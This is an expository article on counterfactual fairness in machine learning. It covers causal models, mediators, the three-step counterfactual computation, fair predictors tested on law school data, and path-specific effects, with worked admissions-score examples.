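# Counterfactual fairness in machine learning: causal paths, mediators and transport-based methods

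## Causal models, mediators and what a counterfactual is

Counterfactual fairness is a criterion for predictions about people, such as credit scores, admissions scores and estimates of the risk of reoffending. A prediction meets the criterion if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group, such as another race or sex, and had everything affected by group membership changed accordingly. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues introduced it in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017).

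The protected attribute, written A, is a person's group membership. It often affects a prediction through other variables, such as grades, income or neighbourhood. A variable that A affects, and that in turn affects the outcome or the prediction, is called a mediator, written M. To apply counterfactual fairness, we need to know how A changes the mediators and be able to work out what a particular person's mediators would have been if A had been different. Structural causal models provide both, but require strong assumptions. Some later methods try to assume less by mapping one group's distribution of features onto another's.

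### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Leaving race or sex out of a model's inputs does not keep it out of the predictions, because other inputs carry the same information. Researchers call this approach fairness through unawareness. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) gives ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples of such proxies. A proxy can also be a set of features that reveals the attribute only in combination, which is harder to spot. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, points out that a visit to one particular website may correlate very slightly with being female, but a browsing history contains many such correlations, and together they give an accurate guess. If a developer deletes the attribute from a large set of features, training tends to produce much the same predictor as before, built from the proxies. *Underrepresentation,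 Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) also attributes the failure to proxies and notes that developers often remove those as well.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) measured how much information about ethnicity and gender remains when an employer anonymises résumés. They generated 100 résumés without names for job advertisements in Singapore, then added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of one of four ethnicities and one of two genders, keeping the qualifications the same. From these additions alone, language models identified ethnicity with F1 scores of 0.925 to 0.997 and gender with 0.911 to 0.980 (F1 is a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect). Languages alone were almost enough to identify ethnicity. Gemini 3 Flash still scored about 0.97 with only the languages left, but 0.130 with all four kinds of detail removed. Identifying gender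 took several weak clues together, and the same model's score rose from 0.474 with languages only to 0.774 with activities added, 0.861 with volunteering and 0.980 with hobbies.

The hiring choices also differed between groups. Tan and colleagues had 18 models choose between each marked résumé and an otherwise identical unmarked one, then ranked the eight groups by how often the models chose their résumés. Chinese men had an average rank of 1.32, and the Indian groups about 6.6. The markers were deliberate stereotypes, so these gaps show how strongly the models respond to such cues and do not estimate discrimination in real hiring.

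Deleting the attribute can even create a group difference where there was none. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that prices car policies by predicted accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars, but they drive no more aggressively than anyone else and have no more accidents. Suppose a driver's taste for red equals the driver's aggressiveness, plus 2 for members of the group. If two drivers both have aggressiveness 3, the group member has a taste of 5 and the other driver has a taste of 3. A formula that uses both taste and group can subtract the 2 and charge them the same, but one that uses only taste will charge the group member more.

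### Structural causal models and causal graphs

In the red-car case the trouble is visible only because the story lays out what causes what. A structural causal model does this with equations. Kusner and colleagues take their definition from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The model consists of

- a set V of observed variables;
- a set U of background variables, which are unobserved and which nothing in V affects, together with a probability distribution over them;
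- a set F of functions, one for each observed variable, that compute the variable from its direct causes and its background variables.

In symbols, each equation has the form

V_i = f_i(pa_i, U_i)

where pa_i stands for the "parents" of V_i, meaning its direct causes among the observed variables. The causal graph is a drawing of the same equations, with an arrow to each variable from every variable on the right-hand side of its equation. Following the arrows must never lead back to the starting point. A variable's descendants are all those one can reach from it along the arrows.

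Take a university that ranks applicants by an admissions score on a 100-point scale, which it computes from school grades (M1) and an entrance test (M2). The attribute A is 0 or 1. The numbers are made up, and the equations are

A = U_A

M1 = 50 + 10A + U1

M2 = 20 + 0.5·M1 + 4A + U2

The background variables U1 and U2 have mean zero and are independent of A and of each other. U1 covers everything else that affects a person's grades, such as effort, health or luck, and U2 does the same for test scores. Being in group 1 adds 10 points to grades. Among people with equal grades, it also adds 4 points to the test score, perhaps because of access to coaching. Each extra point in grades adds half a point to the test score.

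The graph has arrows from A to M1, from A to M2 and from M1 to M2. U_A points into A, U1 into M1 and U2 into M2. Both marks, M1 and M2, point into the admissions score, written Ŷ, the usual symbol for a prediction.

A direct path between two variables is a single arrow, and a mediated path runs through at least one other variable. A affects the test directly (A → M2) and through grades (A → M1 → M2). It affects the admissions score along three mediated paths: A → M1 → Ŷ, A → M2 → Ŷ and A → M1 → M2 → Ŷ. If the university's formula had also used A, there would be a direct arrow A → Ŷ. Deleting the attribute from the inputs would remove that arrow but leave the three mediated paths.

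Once the background variables have values, the equations determine all the other variables. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, therefore treat a person at a particular moment as one setting of the background variables. In the admissions example, a person is a triple of numbers, U_A, U1 and U2, and two people with the same triple have the same group, grades and test mark.

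### Association, intervention and counterfactual

*Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) sorts questions into a hierarchy of association, intervention and counterfactual, or seeing, doing and imagining. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, illustrate it with medicine. An association question asks what a symptom tells us about a disease, an intervention question asks whether taking an aspirin will cure my headache, and a counterfactual question asks whether it was the aspirin that stopped yesterday's headache. A model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer the other two kinds, but the reverse does not hold. For example, data that establish an association may not be enough to determine the effect of an intervention.

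An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant and leaves the other equations unchanged. The notation do(M1 = 65) means setting every applicant's grades to 65, whatever they would otherwise have been.

The admissions example shows the difference between seeing a grade and setting it. Suppose that half the applicants belong to each group and that U1 is either +5 or −5 with equal chances. Grades are then 45 or 55 in group 0, and 55 or 65 in group 1. Applicants with grades of 65 all belong to group 1, so their test marks average 20 + 32.5 + 4 = 56.5. If the university instead tutored everyone up to 65, only half of them would have the 4 extra points from group membership, and the average would be 54.5. Applicants with grades of 45 average 42.5 on the test, but setting everyone's grades to 45 would give an average of 44.5. Applicants whose grades differ by 20 points therefore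 differ by an average of 14 points on the test, but raising grades by 20 points raises test marks by only 10. The other 4 points arise because A is a confounder, a common cause that raises both marks.

The two levels agree for A because no other observed variable in the model affects it. Members of group 1 average 60 in grades and 54 on the test, and those would also be the averages if everyone belonged to group 1. The averages in group 0 are 50 and 45.

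One widely used fairness condition is purely a matter of association. Demographic parity requires that predictions have the same distribution in every group:

P(Ŷ = y | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = y | A = 1) for every value y.

When the prediction is a yes or a no, demographic parity means equal acceptance rates across groups. Anyone with a list of predictions and group memberships can check it, without a causal model. It places no constraint on who within a group gets which prediction. *Classification* gives the example of a company that satisfies demographic parity by hiring at the same rate in two groups, even though it selects diligently in one and carelessly in the other.

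### The three steps of a counterfactual

A counterfactual is the value a variable would have had for the same person if the protected attribute A had been different. Given a structural causal model, one computes it in three steps, which Kusner and colleagues call abduction, action and prediction. As an example, an applicant has A = 0, grades of 54 and a test mark of 50.

Abduction infers the background variables from what one has observed. Putting the applicant's values into the equations gives

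54 = 50 + 10·0 + U1, so U1 = 4

50 = 20 + 0.5·54 + 4·0 + U2 = 47 + U2, so U2 = 3

This applicant's grades are 4 points above the group 0 average, and the test mark is 3 points above the model's prediction for a member of group 0 with those grades.

The action step sets the attribute by replacing the equation A = U_A with A = 1, and leaves the equations for the two marks unchanged.

Prediction recomputes the marks in the order of the graph, with the new attribute and the old background variables:

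M1 = 50 + 10·1 + 4 = 64

M2 = 20 + 0.5·64 + 4·1 + 3 = 59

The counterfactual profile is therefore grades of 64 and a test mark of 59. The grades must be computed first because the test equation uses their new value. Of the 9 points the test mark gains, 4 come through the direct arrow from A and 5 through the higher grades.

This is a statement about the same person because U1 and U2 keep their values. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes this as the standard approach, in which the actual and imagined worlds share their background conditions and differ only because one of the equations is changed. One could also leave the equations alone and suppose that different background conditions had led to A = 1, but the fairness criterion uses the standard approach.

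Leaving out a step produces the answer to a different question, as *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) explains. Without the action step, the result describes an association. Given only that A = 0 and grades are 54, the expected test mark is 47. Without abduction, the result describes an intervention. It gives the averages for everyone under A = 1, which are grades of 60 and a test mark of 54. Kaddour and colleagues explain that an intervention uses the distribution of the background variables before any observation, while a counterfactual uses their distribution after the observation.

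*Counterfactuals and Their Applications*, a chapter of the textbook *Causal Inference in Statistics*, states a theorem that gives a shortcut for linear models. One can compute a counterfactual by taking the best estimate of the variable given the evidence and adding the total effect of the change. Moving A from 0 to 1 raises grades by 10 and the test by 0.5·10 + 4 = 9, so the applicant's marks go from 54 to 64 and from 50 to 59, as before. The shortcut requires everyone to shift by the same amount. If group membership also altered how much each point of grades counts towards the test, the shift would vary from person to person and one would need all three steps.

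It is easy to confuse the counterfactual with a simpler comparison, in which one switches A from 0 to 1 and leaves the marks alone. There may well be a real applicant in group 1 with grades of 54 and a test mark of 50. Abduction gives that applicant quite different background variables:

| | A | U1 | U2 | Grades (M1) | Test (M2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 0 | 4 | 3 | 54 | 50 |
| The applicant's counterfactual | 1 | 4 | 3 | 64 | 59 |
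| A group 1 applicant with the same marks | 1 | −6 | −1 | 54 | 50 |

The group 1 applicant's grades are 6 points below that group's average. In the model, this applicant is a different person who reached the same grades from a different starting point. Kusner and colleagues stress that their definition concerns the counterfactual of one individual, which differs substantially from a comparison between two individuals with the same observed features.

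Abduction does not always determine the background variables exactly. If the test mark were missing, the grades would still give U1 = 4, but U2 could take any value in its distribution, so the counterfactual test mark would also have a distribution, with an average of 20 + 32 + 4 = 56. With yes-or-no variables, some uncertainty often remains even when no data are missing. Kusner and colleagues sketch a model of employment in which members of one group get a job if they are qualified and the employer is not prejudiced, while everyone else needs only the qualifications. Suppose qualifications and prejudice are independent background factors, each present with probability 1/2. For an unemployed member of the disadvantaged group, three combinations are equally likely: no qualifications and a prejudiced employer, no qualifications and an unprejudiced employer, or qualifications and a prejudiced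 employer. Only in the last would this person have had a job as a member of the other group, so the counterfactual probability of employment is 1/3. For a person drawn at random and placed in the other group, it is 1/2. The counterfactual probability is lower because being unemployed is some evidence of lacking the qualifications, and abduction takes that evidence into account.

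## The counterfactual fairness criterion and how to build a predictor that meets it

### The definition

Let X stand for everything observed about a person other than the protected attribute, such as the two marks in the admissions example. Let Ŷ_{A←a'}(U) be the prediction a person with background variables U would receive if A were set to a'. Kusner and colleagues call a predictor counterfactually fair if, for every combination of X = x and A = a,

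P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a'}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every value y and every value a' that A can take.

Both sides of the equation condition on the person's actual features and group, but only the right side switches the attribute. The equation compares distributions because abduction may leave some uncertainty about U. If x and a determine U exactly and the predictor is deterministic, the condition requires the two predictions to be equal.

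The criterion concerns individuals because it must hold for each x and a separately. An alternative condition, P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a)) = P(Ŷ = 1 | do(A = a')), compares only averages under intervention. Kusner and colleagues object that this condition can hold even if half the population suffers strong discrimination and the other half benefits from it. Suppose that switching from group 0 to group 1 would raise half of all applicants' scores by 10 points and lower the other half's by 10. The average effect is zero even though every score depends on group membership.

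The definition does not require accuracy, so a formula that gives everyone a score of 50 satisfies it. A perfect predictor can violate it. If prejudiced employers make members of one group more likely to lose their jobs and then default on loans, group membership is a cause of default, and a predictor that is always right about defaults gives some people a different prediction than they would have received had they belonged to another group. Kusner and colleagues count this as an advantage because it keeps the prediction separate from a recorded outcome that may result from past discrimination.

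### Predictors built from non-descendants

A sufficient condition for counterfactual fairness is that the predictor is a function only of variables that are not descendants of A. Switching A while holding the background variables fixed changes only A and its descendants, so every non-descendant keeps its value, and so does any function of non-descendants.

The background variables count as non-descendants, and this is what makes the result useful in the admissions example. Suppose the university's score is Ŷ = 0.5·M1 + 0.5·M2. Substituting the equations for grades and test marks gives

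Ŷ = 47.5 + 9.5A + 0.75·U1 + 0.5·U2.

The applicant with A = 0, U1 = 4 and U2 = 3 scores 52 but would have scored 61.5 in group 1, so the score is not counterfactually fair. If we replace A in this formula with its average, which is 0.5 when the groups are equally large, the score becomes 52.25 + 0.75·U1 + 0.5·U2. It now depends only on background variables, and the applicant gets 56.75 in either group.

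To compute the new score from the marks, the university adds 4.75 points for applicants in group 0 and subtracts 4.75 for those in group 1, so it has to use the protected attribute A. A linear formula w1·M1 + w2·M2 without A would be fair only if 10·w1 + 9·w2 = 0, because the counterfactual changes grades by 10 points and the test mark by 9. Such a formula would either ignore both marks or give one of them a negative weight.

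People with identical marks now get different scores. The score of the applicant in group 1 who also had grades of 54 and a test mark of 50 drops from 52 to 47.25. Anyone who thinks grades are a legitimate ground for admission, whatever produced them, will object. Kusner and colleagues allow for this objection with a variant of the criterion that exempts chosen causal paths.

Ordinary regression sometimes makes this correction without an extra step. Kusner and colleagues prove that in the red-car example, a linear regression of accidents on colour preference and race subtracts exactly the part of the preference that comes from race. This no longer works if race also affects the recorded outcome, because the regression reproduces that effect.

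The condition also permits a predictor to use the mother's race in place of the applicant's, because a cause of the protected attribute is not a descendant of it. Kusner and colleagues attribute this apparent loophole to an incomplete list of protected attributes, and say the list should include the mother's race too.

### Three levels of assumption

In practice nobody hands the developer U1 and U2. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three ways of finding usable inputs, each with stronger assumptions than the one before:

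- Level 1 uses only observed variables that are not descendants of A. The developer needs to know which variables those are, and nothing else about the causal model. Often there are few or none. In the admissions example both marks are descendants, which leaves only a constant score.
- Level 2 postulates unobserved variables, such as a student's knowledge, that influence the observed ones with some randomness. The developer infers their distribution from the person's features and group.
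- Level 3 postulates deterministic equations, for instance with additive errors, V_i = f_i(pa_i) + e_i. The errors are then whatever remains after subtracting f_i(pa_i) from the observed value, as in the calculation of U1 and U2, and the predictor takes them as inputs.

Their learning algorithm, FairLearning, covers all three. For each person in the training data, it draws m samples of the background variables from their distribution given that person's features and group, then replaces the person's record with m copies, one for each sample. It then fits a predictor to the outcomes, using only the sampled background variables and the observed non-descendants of A as inputs. For a new person, it draws samples again and averages the predictions.

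FairLearning takes the causal model as given. Infinitely many sets of structural equations fit the same data, even experimental data, so Kusner and colleagues advise treating the equations as provisional conjectures.

### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried the method on a Law School Admission Council dataset that has since become a standard test case. It covers students who entered American law schools in the autumn of 1991. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), the study took place against a background of anecdotal reports that few black candidates were passing the bar exam, and it tracked students through law school and up to five attempts at the exam. According to *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), 163 of the 172 accredited schools took part, with about 23,000 of some 40,000 new students. *Assessing the Potential Impact of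 a Nationwide Class-Based Affirmative Action System* (2015) puts the number of students at over 27,000, or 70% of the entering class.

Researchers mostly use smaller, cleaned extracts. The one in *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) has 20,798 students and 12 attributes, including race, sex, undergraduate grades, LSAT (law school entrance exam) score, first-year law school grades and whether the student passed the bar. Everyone in the data had already entered law school, although researchers usually frame their experiments as a school assessing applicants.

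Kusner and colleagues predicted first-year averages using data on 21,790 students, with race and sex as protected attributes. They trained on 80% of the students and tested on the rest. Because they believed that race and sex influence undergraduate grades, LSAT scores and first-year averages, no inputs were available for level 1. For level 2, they postulated a single unobserved variable, knowledge (K), that is independent of race and sex. In this model, knowledge, race and sex determine the means of undergraduate grades, LSAT scores and first-year averages. For level 3, they predicted grades and LSAT scores from race and sex and used the residuals (actual minus predicted values) as inputs.

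| Model | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Grades, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | Grades, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair K (level 2) | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair Add (level 3) | Residuals of grades and LSAT | 0.918 |

The root-mean-square error measures how far predictions typically miss. First-year averages on the same scale range from roughly −3.4 to 3.5. Fair Add has a lower error than Fair K because its stronger assumptions let it keep more of the information in the two entrance measures.

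To test the full and unaware models for fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed that the level 2 causal model was true, used it to simulate students with their actual and counterfactual race or sex, and compared the distributions of predictions. Every change of race shifted the full model's predictions and, to a lesser extent, the unaware model's. Changing sex made almost no difference to either, since the fitted causal model gave sex a very weak effect on grades and LSAT scores. The test cannot show that the causal model is right, because it assumes that the model is true. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that causal methods are normally assessed on simulations in which their assumptions hold.

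### What the criterion costs in accuracy

The increase in error from 0.873 to 0.918 is more significant than it looks, because first-year averages are hard to predict even with all the data. Ma, Zhang and Guo (2023), in *Learning for Counterfactual Fairness from Observational Data*, ran a similar comparison on 20,412 of the students, with race as the only protected attribute, and included a predictor that gives everyone the same value. That constant predictor had an error of 0.952, compared with 0.896 for the full model, 0.909 for the unaware model and 0.932 for a level 2 fair model. The full model therefore reduces the constant predictor's error by 0.056, while the fair model reduces it by only 0.020, which means losing nearly two thirds of the improvement.

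Some of this loss comes from the method and some from the criterion itself. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, worked out the part that no method can avoid. They assume that U is independent of A and that a person's features and group together determine U, so that everyone has exactly one counterfactual. Let φ be the most accurate predictor without any fairness constraint, and let x' be the features that a person with features x and group a would have had in the other group, a'. The most accurate fair predictor is then

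φ_CF(x, a) = P(A = a)·φ(x, a) + P(A = a')·φ(x', a').

The method averages the person's actual and counterfactual predictions, weighted by the sizes of the groups. It does this because a fair predictor must give both versions of the person the same number, and the weighted mean of the two expected outcomes is the number with the smallest expected squared error. If the university's original score were the best predictor of later performance, the applicant's fair score would be 0.5·52 + 0.5·61.5 = 56.75, the same as before.

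For squared error, the unavoidable cost is

σ_A² · E_U[(E[Y | U, A = 1] − E[Y | U, A = 0])²],

where σ_A² is the variance of A, equal to the product of the two group shares. In the admissions example the gap in expected outcomes is 9.5 points for everyone, so the cost is 0.25 · 9.5² ≈ 22.6. Suppose the best unconstrained predictor has a root-mean-square error of 10 points. The best fair one would have an error of √122.6, or about 11.1. For yes-or-no outcomes and the usual logarithmic loss, the cost is I(A; Y | U), the information that group membership carries about the outcome once U is known.

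Both formulas give zero when people with the same background variables have the same prospects in either group, as in the red-car example. The criterion reduces accuracy only to the extent that group membership affects the recorded outcome. If supervisors give members of one group lower ratings for the same work, a predictor of ratings loses accuracy because it no longer predicts their bias. If the outcome records a real difference, such as in loan repayments, the lost accuracy has a real cost for the lender.

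Zhou and colleagues also turned the formula into a procedure that works with any trained predictor. It generates the person's counterfactual features, runs the predictor on both the actual and counterfactual features, and averages the results. The averaged prediction is exactly counterfactually fair if the counterfactuals are correct, even if the predictor is inaccurate. If the counterfactuals are estimated, the procedure's predictions for a person and for their counterfactual version differ on average by at most L·ε, where ε is the largest error in the estimated features and L is the most a unit change in the features can change the prediction.

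In simulations where every method had the true counterfactuals, averaging was more accurate than training on U, although both were perfectly fair. The advantage must come from the fitting, because when U is independent of A, the weighted average equals E[Y | U], which a predictor trained on U would also reach given enough data and flexibility. On simulated law school data with estimated counterfactuals, a version that added counterfactual versions of students to the training set, with the students' original outcomes, was fairer and more accurate than training on U.

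The formula requires one definite counterfactual per person, which level 2 models do not supply. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues, 2026) derives the corresponding result for a setting where a student's ability is recoverable from the data but chance also affects coursework. The fair predictor ranks a student's original prediction among those of students with the same ability in the same group, then averages the predictions at that rank in each group. When the predictor is estimated from n people, its unfairness and excess squared error both shrink roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3).

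### When the causal graph is only partly known

Level 1 requires the least causal knowledge, but it still requires knowing which variables are descendants of A. Causal discovery algorithms try to infer the graph from data by looking for conditional independencies, but several graphs usually imply the same ones. For example, A → B → C and A ← B ← C both imply that A and C are independent given B. The output is therefore a graph in which only some of the lines have arrowheads.

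Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph*, showed how to use such a graph to classify variables by whether they descend from A. A variable is a definite descendant if it descends from A in every graph compatible with the output, a definite non-descendant if it does so in none, and a possible descendant otherwise. Their algorithm sorts the variables without listing all the graphs. Their predictor Fair uses only definite non-descendants, while FairRelax also uses possible descendants, at some risk of unfairness.

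They tested both on random linear models, with 100 graphs of each size. With 10 variables, the average gap between a person's actual and counterfactual predictions was 0.288 for a model that used everything, 0.200 for one that left out only the protected attribute, 0.023 for FairRelax and zero for Fair. The prediction errors, in the same order, were 0.621, 0.637, 1.031 and 1.137. Knowing the true graph would have reduced Fair's error only to 1.065, so most of the lost accuracy came from dropping descendants rather than from uncertainty about the graph. With 40 variables, Fair lost less accuracy, with an error of 0.800 against 0.600 for the full model.

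If nothing in the graph causes A, which is plausible for sex, no possible descendants remain. Every line at A must then point away from it. Suppose one leads to B, and an undirected line joins B to C, which has no line to A. The line between B and C must point to C, because arrows from A and C meeting at B would have produced a pattern of independence that the algorithm could detect. Repeating this reasoning directs further lines until every variable is either a definite descendant or a definite non-descendant of A.

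Zuo and colleagues applied this to 395 secondary school students, with sex as the protected attribute and mathematics grades as the outcome. The algorithm identified four descendants of sex: study time, going out, and drinking on weekdays and at weekends. Dropping these and sex removed a gap of 0.761 between actual and counterfactual predictions and raised the error only from 3.490 to 3.509. The result depends on the discovered graph being right, and the method assumes no hidden common causes and no selection bias. Like level 1, the method would leave nothing to predict from in the law school data as Kusner and colleagues model them. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) reduces the demands on causal discovery by working with clusters of variables, but it aims for a criterion based on interventions, which does not protect each individual.

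### Learning to generate the counterfactuals

Other researchers keep the protected attribute's descendants and train neural networks to generate the descendants' counterfactual values. Ma, Zhang and Guo's method, CLAIRE, compresses each person's data into a code that carries as little information about the protected attribute as possible, then decodes it with a different value of that attribute. It trains a predictor to represent the real and generated versions of the person similarly. On the law school data, CLAIRE's error was 0.909, as low as the unaware model's, and its predictions shifted no more between the actual and counterfactual worlds than those of the level 2 fair model. However, this comparison used whole distributions of predictions, so it would miss individual changes that cancel out. Ma, Zhang and Guo concede that counterfactual fairness is impossible in principle without any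 causal model, and CLAIRE relies on general assumptions, such as that nothing causes the protected attribute.

Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, skip the background variables and generate counterfactual mediators directly. A generator network receives a person's mediators, group and other features, and produces the mediators for the other group. A second network tries to tell which of the two sets is the observed one, and the generator learns to make that difficult. A predictor h then trains on its ordinary loss plus a penalty,

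λ · E[(h(X, M) − h(X, M̂'))²],

where X here means only the features that A does not affect, M̂' is the generated mediator, and a larger λ buys more fairness at the expense of accuracy.

They prove that this works for a single continuous mediator that always rises, or always falls, with its background variable, assuming that no hidden common cause links group and mediator. The generator then converges to one of two answers. Either the person keeps the same rank in the other group, or the ranks reverse, so that the top person in one group corresponds to the bottom person in the other. If U1 follows a continuous distribution symmetric around zero, the applicant with grades of 54 would have a counterfactual grade of 64 under the first answer and 56 under the second. Both answers fit the observed data equally well, so the method trains ten generators and applies the largest of their penalties.

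On simulated law school data, with sex as the protected attribute and bar passage as the outcome, the method outscored earlier methods by up to about 30% on a measure that subtracts a multiple of unfairness from accuracy. Compared with COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, it lowered the share of black defendants wrongly rated high-risk from 41.98% to 35.19% and raised overall accuracy from 66.4% to 67.5%, but it also raised the rate of missed reoffenders from 26.9% to 30.3%. These figures do not measure counterfactual fairness, since the true counterfactuals of real defendants are unknown. The predictor also does not take A as an input, so it cannot add or subtract points by group as the corrected admissions score does. A strict penalty will therefore make it discard much of the information in the mediators.

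### FairPFN

*FairPFN* (Robertson, Hollmann and colleagues, 2025) does not need the user to supply a causal graph. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, trained entirely on synthetic tables. Each table comes from a randomly generated structural causal model with a yes-or-no protected attribute that has no causes. The program generates the outcome twice, once normally and once with all arrows out of the protected attribute removed, which gives the fair outcome. The transformer learns to predict the fair outcomes from the table with the normal ones. After training on about 1.5 million causal models, it can make predictions for a new table with the protected attribute labelled, without further training. In effect, it averages over the causal explanations that fit the table, weighted by how common they were in training.

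The researchers tested FairPFN on 600 synthetic datasets of six kinds. On 40% of them, no competing method was at least as good as FairPFN on both fairness and accuracy and better on one, even though some competitors used the true background variables or counterfactuals. One of the strongest competitors averaged each person's actual and counterfactual predictions, which fits the theorem of Zhou and colleagues. The difference between FairPFN's predictions and that average had a mean of 0.00 and a standard deviation of 0.06.

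On the law school data and a census dataset of adult incomes, the average effect of race on FairPFN's predicted probabilities was below 0.01, and its accuracy was close to that of an unconstrained model. Individual predictions changed by less than 0.05 in the law school data. For the census data, the paper reports a maximum change of 0.2 in the main text but 0.75 in an appendix, so predictions for a few people may change a lot even though the average effect is small. All these figures depend on counterfactuals computed from a graph that the researchers assumed.

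FairPFN depends on new data resembling its training data. When the protected attribute has causes of its own, or when there are several protected attributes, it behaves like an ordinary classifier and removes little or none of their effect. Its results vary most on tables with fewer than 250 rows. In the law school data, it reduced the influence of race but made predictions correlate more strongly with sex. The training target seems to matter more than the causal training data. In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, Liu and Khalil (2026) found only moderate and inconsistent improvements in fairness with TabPFN, a related model that also learns from synthetic causal models but predicts ordinary outcomes.

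## Measuring the effect that runs along chosen causal paths

Counterfactual fairness covers the whole effect of group membership on a prediction. Someone who objects to only part of that effect needs to measure that part separately. In the admissions example, belonging to group 1 adds 9.5 points to the score, and a university might object to the points that come through grades but accept those that come from coaching for the test.

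### Direct and indirect effects

Group membership affects the test mark both directly and through grades. To isolate the direct effect, we can ask what mark an applicant from group 0 would get as a member of group 1 with unchanged grades. The calculation uses A = 1 in the test equation and A = 0 in the grades equation. The result is a nested counterfactual, written Y(a, M(a')), which is the value the outcome Y would take if A were a and the mediator M had the value it would have taken if A were a'.

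The applicant with U1 = 4 and U2 = 3 has a test mark of 50 and would have had 59 in group 1. The mixture lies between the two:

M2(1, M1(0)) = 20 + 0.5·54 + 4 + 3 = 54

The direct effect is the step from 50 to 54, and the indirect effect is the step from 54 to 59. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define both as population averages:

natural direct effect = E[Y(a, M(a'))] − E[Y(a')]

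natural indirect effect = E[Y(a)] − E[Y(a, M(a'))]

Adding the two effects cancels the nested term and leaves the total effect. Nabi and Shpitser use smoking to show that such mixtures can be realistic. Smoking exposes a person to smoke and nicotine. If only the smoke causes lung cancer, while nicotine affects health in other ways, then a nicotine patch gives someone a smoker's nicotine and a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer.

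These natural effects differ from the controlled direct effect, which fixes the mediator at one chosen value for everyone. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes a patient who takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because without the drug the patient takes no aspirin, and without aspirin the drug does nothing. It does have a controlled direct effect if we fix the aspirin at a normal dose. Pearl connects the natural direct effect to a 1996 American court ruling on employment discrimination. The court asked whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". Pearl reads "everything else" as the qualifications this employee actually had.

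### Splitting the 9.5 points

A path-specific effect generalises this idea to any set of paths. We give A its new value along the chosen paths and its old value along all others, then see how far the outcome moves. For the path through the test alone, *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Hidden Recanting Witnesses* (2026) writes the effect with one nested counterfactual inside another. In the notation of the admissions example, it is

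E[Ŷ(M1(0), M2(1, M1(0)))] − E[Ŷ(M1(0), M2(0, M1(0)))].

Grades keep their group 0 value everywhere, and only the arrow from A to the test changes. That adds 4 points to the test and 2 to the score, since the test has a weight of 0.5. The other paths work the same way:

| Path | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Grades alone (A → M1 → Ŷ) | 0.5 · 10 | 5 |
| Grades, then test (A → M1 → M2 → Ŷ) | 0.5 · 0.5 · 10 | 2.5 |
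| Test alone (A → M2 → Ŷ) | 0.5 · 4 | 2 |

The direct effect on the score is zero because the formula does not use A.

These parts add up to 9.5 in any order because all the equations are linear. Suppose instead that grades count for more on the test in group 1, so that the test equation gains a term 0.1·A·(M1 − 50). For an applicant with U1 = U2 = 0, moving to group 1 then raises grades from 50 to 60 and the test mark from 45 to 55. If we switch the direct arrow to group 1 first, while grades are still 50, the test mark gains 4 points, and the higher grades then add 6. If we change the grades first, they add 5 points, and the direct arrow then adds 5. The path through the test alone therefore contributes either 2 or 2.5 points to the score, and the path through grades and then the test contributes 3 or 2.5.

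Nabi and Shpitser define the effects in a fixed order, with the direct effect first, so the parts always add up to the total. Pearl measures both effects from the same starting point, which here gives a direct effect of 4 and an indirect effect of 5, leaving one of the test's 10 extra points in neither. Anyone who reports a percentage of a gap as "direct" has therefore either chosen an order or assumed that the order does not matter.

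### Path-specific counterfactual fairness

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair towards an individual if it would have been the same had the protected attribute been different along the unfair paths only. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*, give a general formula. Let π be the set of unfair paths and o whatever we know about the person. The requirement is

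P(Ŷ = y under a' along π and a elsewhere | o) = P(Ŷ = y under a everywhere | o).

If π contains every path and o contains the person's group and all their features, the requirement is ordinary counterfactual fairness. If o is empty, it concerns only the average effect across the population. Wu and colleagues also allow a tolerance τ, so a predictor passes if the two probabilities differ by at most τ.

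Suppose the university considers the effect of group membership on grades unfair but its direct effect on the test acceptable. (Whether it should is disputed.) The unfair paths are then the two that pass through grades, which together account for 7.5 points. There are two main ways to remove their effect.

### Constraining the effect during fitting

Nabi and Shpitser build the restriction into the fitting of the model:

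1. Draw the causal graph and mark the unfair paths.
2. Express the effect along those paths as a formula that uses only observed data.
3. Choose limits for the effect, such as zero on both sides.
4. Fit the model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the data most probable, but consider only parameters that keep the estimated effect within the limits.

The result describes a hypothetical "fair world" that differs as little as possible from the data. In the simplest case, where the model is linear and only the direct path is marked unfair, setting the effect to zero is the same as dropping A from the regression. The limits can also force an effect to be larger than it is in the data, and Nabi and Shpitser propose this as a way to formalise affirmative action.

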